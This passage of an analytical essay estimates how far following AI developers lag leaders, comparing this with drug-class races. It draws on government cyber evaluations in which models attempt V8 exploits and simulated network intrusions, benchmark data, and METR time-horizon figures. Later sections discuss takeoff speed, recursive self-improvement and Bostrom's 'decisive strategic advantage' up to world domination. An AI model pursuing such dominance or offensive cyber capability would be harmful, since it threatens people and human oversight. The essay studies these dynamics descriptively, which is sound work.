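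The British and American institutes then asked Kimi K3 to write working attacks for 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%.

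The leaders had achieved arbitrary code execution on these tasks and the follower had not, so the lag was still growing. A formula that starts from the follower's score would miss this lag, because a score of 32% matches some earlier closed model's regardless of what the follower can't do.

Differences in reliability make it even harder to say when a lag has ended. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. It had therefore matched them if one success is enough, but was well behind in how often it succeeded. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the drug counts, because a drug is either approved or not.

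UK AISI gives a related reason for caution. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyberattack skills that the institute had seen. It warns that its estimate of 4–7 months, based on how long open models took to match earlier and smaller advances, does not predict how long they will take to match the April ones.

### Release dates and internal dates

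All of these lags depend on when a company lets others see its model. OpenAI announced o3 and its results on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. The first Chinese model to pass it in Epoch AI's May 2026 scores was Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026. The lag is 9.4 months from o3's release and 13.2 months from its announcement, and OpenAI must have had the model before announcing it.

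As with drugs, delays in releasing finished models change the measured lag only when one developer waits longer than the other. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate of the lag may be too low. A follower has less to protect by holding a model back if the leader has already released a better one. But followers also have unreleased models, and little is public about how long they hold them back.

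### Benchmarks that are too easy

A benchmark stops separating models once they all score close to 100%. Stanford HAI observes that some tests meant to last for years now reach this point within months. CAISI's results show the effect within a single evaluation. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79% respectively.

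CAISI's formula explains why both results can be true. It rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves one kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. On an easier kind that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 should manage 99.7%, so the two models would score nearly the same on a test made up of such tasks.

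Harder tests can change a model's ranking. In late October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding more realistic software engineering tasks, scientific research tasks and private questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) reports that the best Chinese model dropped from fourth place to twelfth, although the model had not changed. It scored 47 on the new index, while the top three American models scored between 62 and 65.

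Public tests are also less reliable because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune more aggressively than closed ones, which is another reason its four-month figure may be too low. UK AISI's estimate is probably too high, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested.

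## What carries over from drugs to AI

Writers on AI have compared its developers to countries racing for the atomic bomb and to the great powers of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody seems to have compared them to drug companies racing within a class, so the argument below is an inference from the drug evidence:

1. Before anyone succeeds, all the rivals share a doubt about whether the goal is reachable.
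2. The first success removes that doubt for everyone.
3. Rivals already at work speed up, and other companies join them.
4. The leader's time alone therefore shrinks towards the spread in the rivals' finishing times.

The evidence for a shared doubt is good. Companies dropped a drug about twice as often after a rival's drug with the same target failed in the same disease, which suggests that they took the failure as evidence about their own. *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, an essay on drug development, explains why a success is so informative. Once a company has the right target, most of the remaining work is engineering, such as finding a molecule and designing the trials. Choosing the target is a question of biology, and drugs most often fail in Phase II, when researchers first test that choice in patients.

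There is less evidence that rivals speed up. Companies did start more Phase II trials after another drug with the same mechanism had succeeded, and Glaxo changed its target the day after a lecture. But it isn't clear that a rival's success makes companies finish their trials any sooner, and since 2017 some may have slowed down to see a rival's results first.

The conclusion about the lag holds only if some rivals are already well advanced when the leader succeeds. A company that waits for the leader's proof of concept before it starts human trials usually finishes years behind. Most of the rivals that arrived within a year or two had started before anyone knew the leader's drug would work. Nearly two-thirds of first drugs had no follow-on drug.

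A first success therefore limits the lag to roughly one development time, if anyone tries to follow and succeeds. Parallel work shortens the lag further. Both effects should also exist in AI, but differences between the two fields change how large the effects are.

### Six differences

| Feature | Drugs | AI | Effect on AI lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals can see before a success | Patent applications and registered trials | Much less | Longer |
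| Regulator's clock | Years of trials for leader and follower alike | No equivalent | Much shorter |
| Protection of ideas | Patents, which also publish the idea | Mostly secrecy | Longer, until the secret gets out |
| Cost of entry | Trials, paid for in stages | Computing power | Longer |
| Able rivals | Many, spread over many targets | Few, with similar goals | Shorter |
| Help from a lead | Mainly revenue | Revenue and faster research | Longer |

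A drug company usually reveals its idea years before it can sell anything, because the patent office publishes its application and it must legally register its later trials. AI developers can keep a new method secret until they release a model, and often afterwards, so rivals may have no chance to respond before the release.

The time regulation takes probably explains most of the difference between lags of years in drugs and lags of months in AI. A late starter in drugs has to run the same kinds of trials as the leader and then wait about ten months for the FDA's review. McNamee and colleagues found that follow-on drugs spend almost as much time in clinical development as first-in-class drugs. No regulator makes AI developers test a model for years, so a follower that knows what to build can finish in a fraction of the time the leader took. But regulation delays drug leaders too. A drug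 company earns nothing from a new drug while the FDA reviews it, whereas an AI developer can use a new model internally on the day it is ready.

A drug patent stops rivals from selling the leader's molecule, but it also discloses what the molecule is. AI developers rely more on secrecy, which keeps the information itself from rivals. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

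Secrets of this kind can lengthen a lag even when they leak. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. But an AI developer that works out a rival's secret method for itself can generally use it unchanged, while a drug company has to find a different molecule.

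Entry is expensive in both fields. A drug company can pay for one trial phase at a time and stop if a rival's failure discredits the target. A developer of frontier models needs a lot of computing power before it has anything to sell, while companies already selling models can use their revenue to buy more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The expense of computing power should lengthen the lag more for newcomers than for companies that already have the computers.

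There are far fewer capable AI developers than drug companies, but they compete more directly. Drug companies spread their work across well over a thousand targets, most of which have fewer than ten drugs in development. The leading AI developers all build general-purpose models with overlapping skills, so when one of them reaches a capability, the others almost always want it too. A handful of rivals is enough to keep the lag short. In the bell-curve model, going from five finishers to ten cuts the average gap between the two fastest by only a fifth.

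### What a lead is worth

In drugs, a lead buys market share. Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, measured how much, using 50 later entrants approved from 1988 to 2009. They kept only drugs that American and French regulators considered little or no better than existing ones, so that differences in quality would not distort the result. For the second drug on the market, they estimated

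peak share = 0.23 + 0.46a − 0.009q − 0.06c

where a is the drug's share of promotional spending, q is its delay in quarters, and c is 1 if a third drug follows and 0 if not. The average second drug had 53% of the promotional spending. If it arrived two years late and later faced a third drug, its share peaked at 34%. With no delay it would have reached 41%, so the two years cost it about seven percentage points.

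The formula does not count delay beyond 3.5 years. Ridley told Medlyn, in *Why launching a new drug first is key*, that patients with chronic diseases stay on their medicines for a long time and have no reason to switch to one that is basically the same.

Later entrants with a better drug can do much more to erode the first drug's lead. *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, a McKinsey study by Cha and Yu (2014), covers 492 launches in 131 drug classes, including launches of improved drugs. Ten years after the first launch in a class, the first drug's market share was on average six percentage points above an equal split among the competing drugs, but it led the market in fewer than half of the classes.

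A lead of three years or more helped a fair amount, but Cha and Yu call a lead of a year or less "meaningless". Half of the classes that DiMasi and Paquette listed for 1995–98 had a second drug within a year, so being first may have helped many of those companies very little. First drugs from smaller companies won less than an equal share of the market. L.E.K. Consulting finds that a company that follows within two years with a stronger drug can win a large share and sometimes overtake the leader. However, the advantage of being first has grown from five percentage points for launches in 1986–2000 to ten for later ones.

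People who worry about a lead in AI have in mind a much larger advantage than the first drug in a class has over its rivals. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a developer with an early lead in human-level AI puts its systems to work, reinvests the proceeds and gets steadily further ahead. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is larger still, extending to complete world domination. Both ideas depend on a lead that grows, but a drug's lead has little chance to grow because the drug remains the same molecule while its rivals catch up.

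### Why months mislead

In AI, by the time a follower matches the leader's old model, the leader usually has a better one. We therefore need to know how fast the leader is improving, as well as how many months behind the follower is, to estimate how much their models differ in ability.

METR's estimates allow a rough conversion. It measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that on METR's largely software tasks this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. If a follower is L months behind, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

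2^(L / 3.6)

The table compares this with a world in which progress is half as fast.

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.2 |

The leader's advantage can grow while the lag shrinks. If progress doubled in speed and the lag fell from seven months to four, the leader's advantage in task length would grow from a factor of 2.0 to 2.2, even though the follower would seem to be catching up. The lag would have to halve to keep the advantage constant. Between the leading companies, where the median lag was about 40 days, the advantage is still small.

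The conversion is more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring the ability of either. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's task length by the same factor doesn't affect the ratio between two models. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10%, the factor for a 12-month lag would lie between 8 and 13.

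A factor of ten is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose more evenly with each doubling of task length, which makes the conversion safer for today's models, whose tasks are much longer.

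In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the deeper problem that no scale for AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. We can say that the leader's tasks are four times as long, but we can't say that the leader is four times as capable, or know whether the difference would matter in a conflict. The factors may also be too large for other kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around 2024 on several measures, but warns that the speed-up may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

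### Lags and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom made a similar argument about a much larger jump in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human a takeoff, and argues that how much a lag matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Either outcome is possible for a takeoff of intermediate length.

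He looked at how far the second superpower lagged behind the first in six technology races. The lag was 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical for important technologies.

The median gap in the six cases from Bostrom's list is 20 months (about 1.7 years), which falls between the medians for drug classes opened in 1995–98 (1.2 years) and in 2005–2011 (2.3 years). With only six cases, the agreement may be a coincidence. Like the Tufts counts, the list is also weakened by including only races in which someone came second.

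Bostrom anticipated part of the argument from drugs, noting that showing an invention is feasible can encourage others to develop it independently. But he expected a limit to how short the lag between a leader and its rivals could become, because a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, three rivals released their own within six months. A switch can evidently be quicker than he expected, at least for companies that had already done related work.

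He also explains how a lead can become decisive when two takeoffs overlap. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months early. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and explosive for the last three. The leader then finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the explosive stage until month 15. A six-month lead, which would hardly matter in a drug class, would give the leader three months with a vastly superior system and no close rival.

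The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He added that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a company with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase, so his objection weakens as AI companies grow.

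Grace added that before an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from outside the project. The rest of the world must therefore be improving about as fast as the project.

### Can a short lead grow?

Kokotajlo (2019) thought one project could pull ahead even in a gradual takeoff. During the industrial era, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have taken over the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage, and a company could perhaps keep its discoveries secret for that long.

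He later explained a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Imagine two identical cars that speed up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public discoveries help both the leader and its rival, the gap in seconds shrinks.

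How far ahead the leader ends up depends heavily on who speeds up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its rate of progress doubles. The table shows its position a year later, with progress measured in months of work at the old speed.

| Who speeds up | Leader's advantage in progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, thanks to shared discoveries | 3 | 1.5 months |
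| Each on reaching the same level of capability | 6 | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 15 | 15 months |

The strongest argument for short leads is that AI developers will stay in the first two rows. Drug companies with access to the same science often reached the same target within a year or two of one another, and the leading AI developers have been matching one another within weeks. If AI speeds up research because the models have become good enough, a follower gets the same benefit once its own models are as good. Other researchers benefit even sooner when the leader sells access to its models.

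The best argument that leads in AI will grow is that AI now helps to build its successors, which no drug has done. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the leader keeps its strongest models and its methods to itself, only that company benefits from their help.

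This evidence shows that the leader's research can speed up, but not that its lead is growing. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The assessment also covered research inside only one company, so we can't tell from it whether research at OpenAI or Google has sped up just as much.

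It is also uncertain whether the acceleration will feed on itself, which is known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the results rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because progress has already doubled in speed mainly through extra AI labour. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and that some better methods may appear only when developers train larger models. If so, a lead in AI researchers would be less valuable and a lead in computing power would be more valuable.

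If one developer began to pull away, the usual measurements would understate its lead. In the last row of the table, the follower has just reached the level the leader had 7.5 months earlier, so a benchmark comparison would show a lag of 7.5 months. At its own speed, however, the follower would need 15 months to reach the leader's current level. The measured lag would be even shorter if the leader had not released its newest models.
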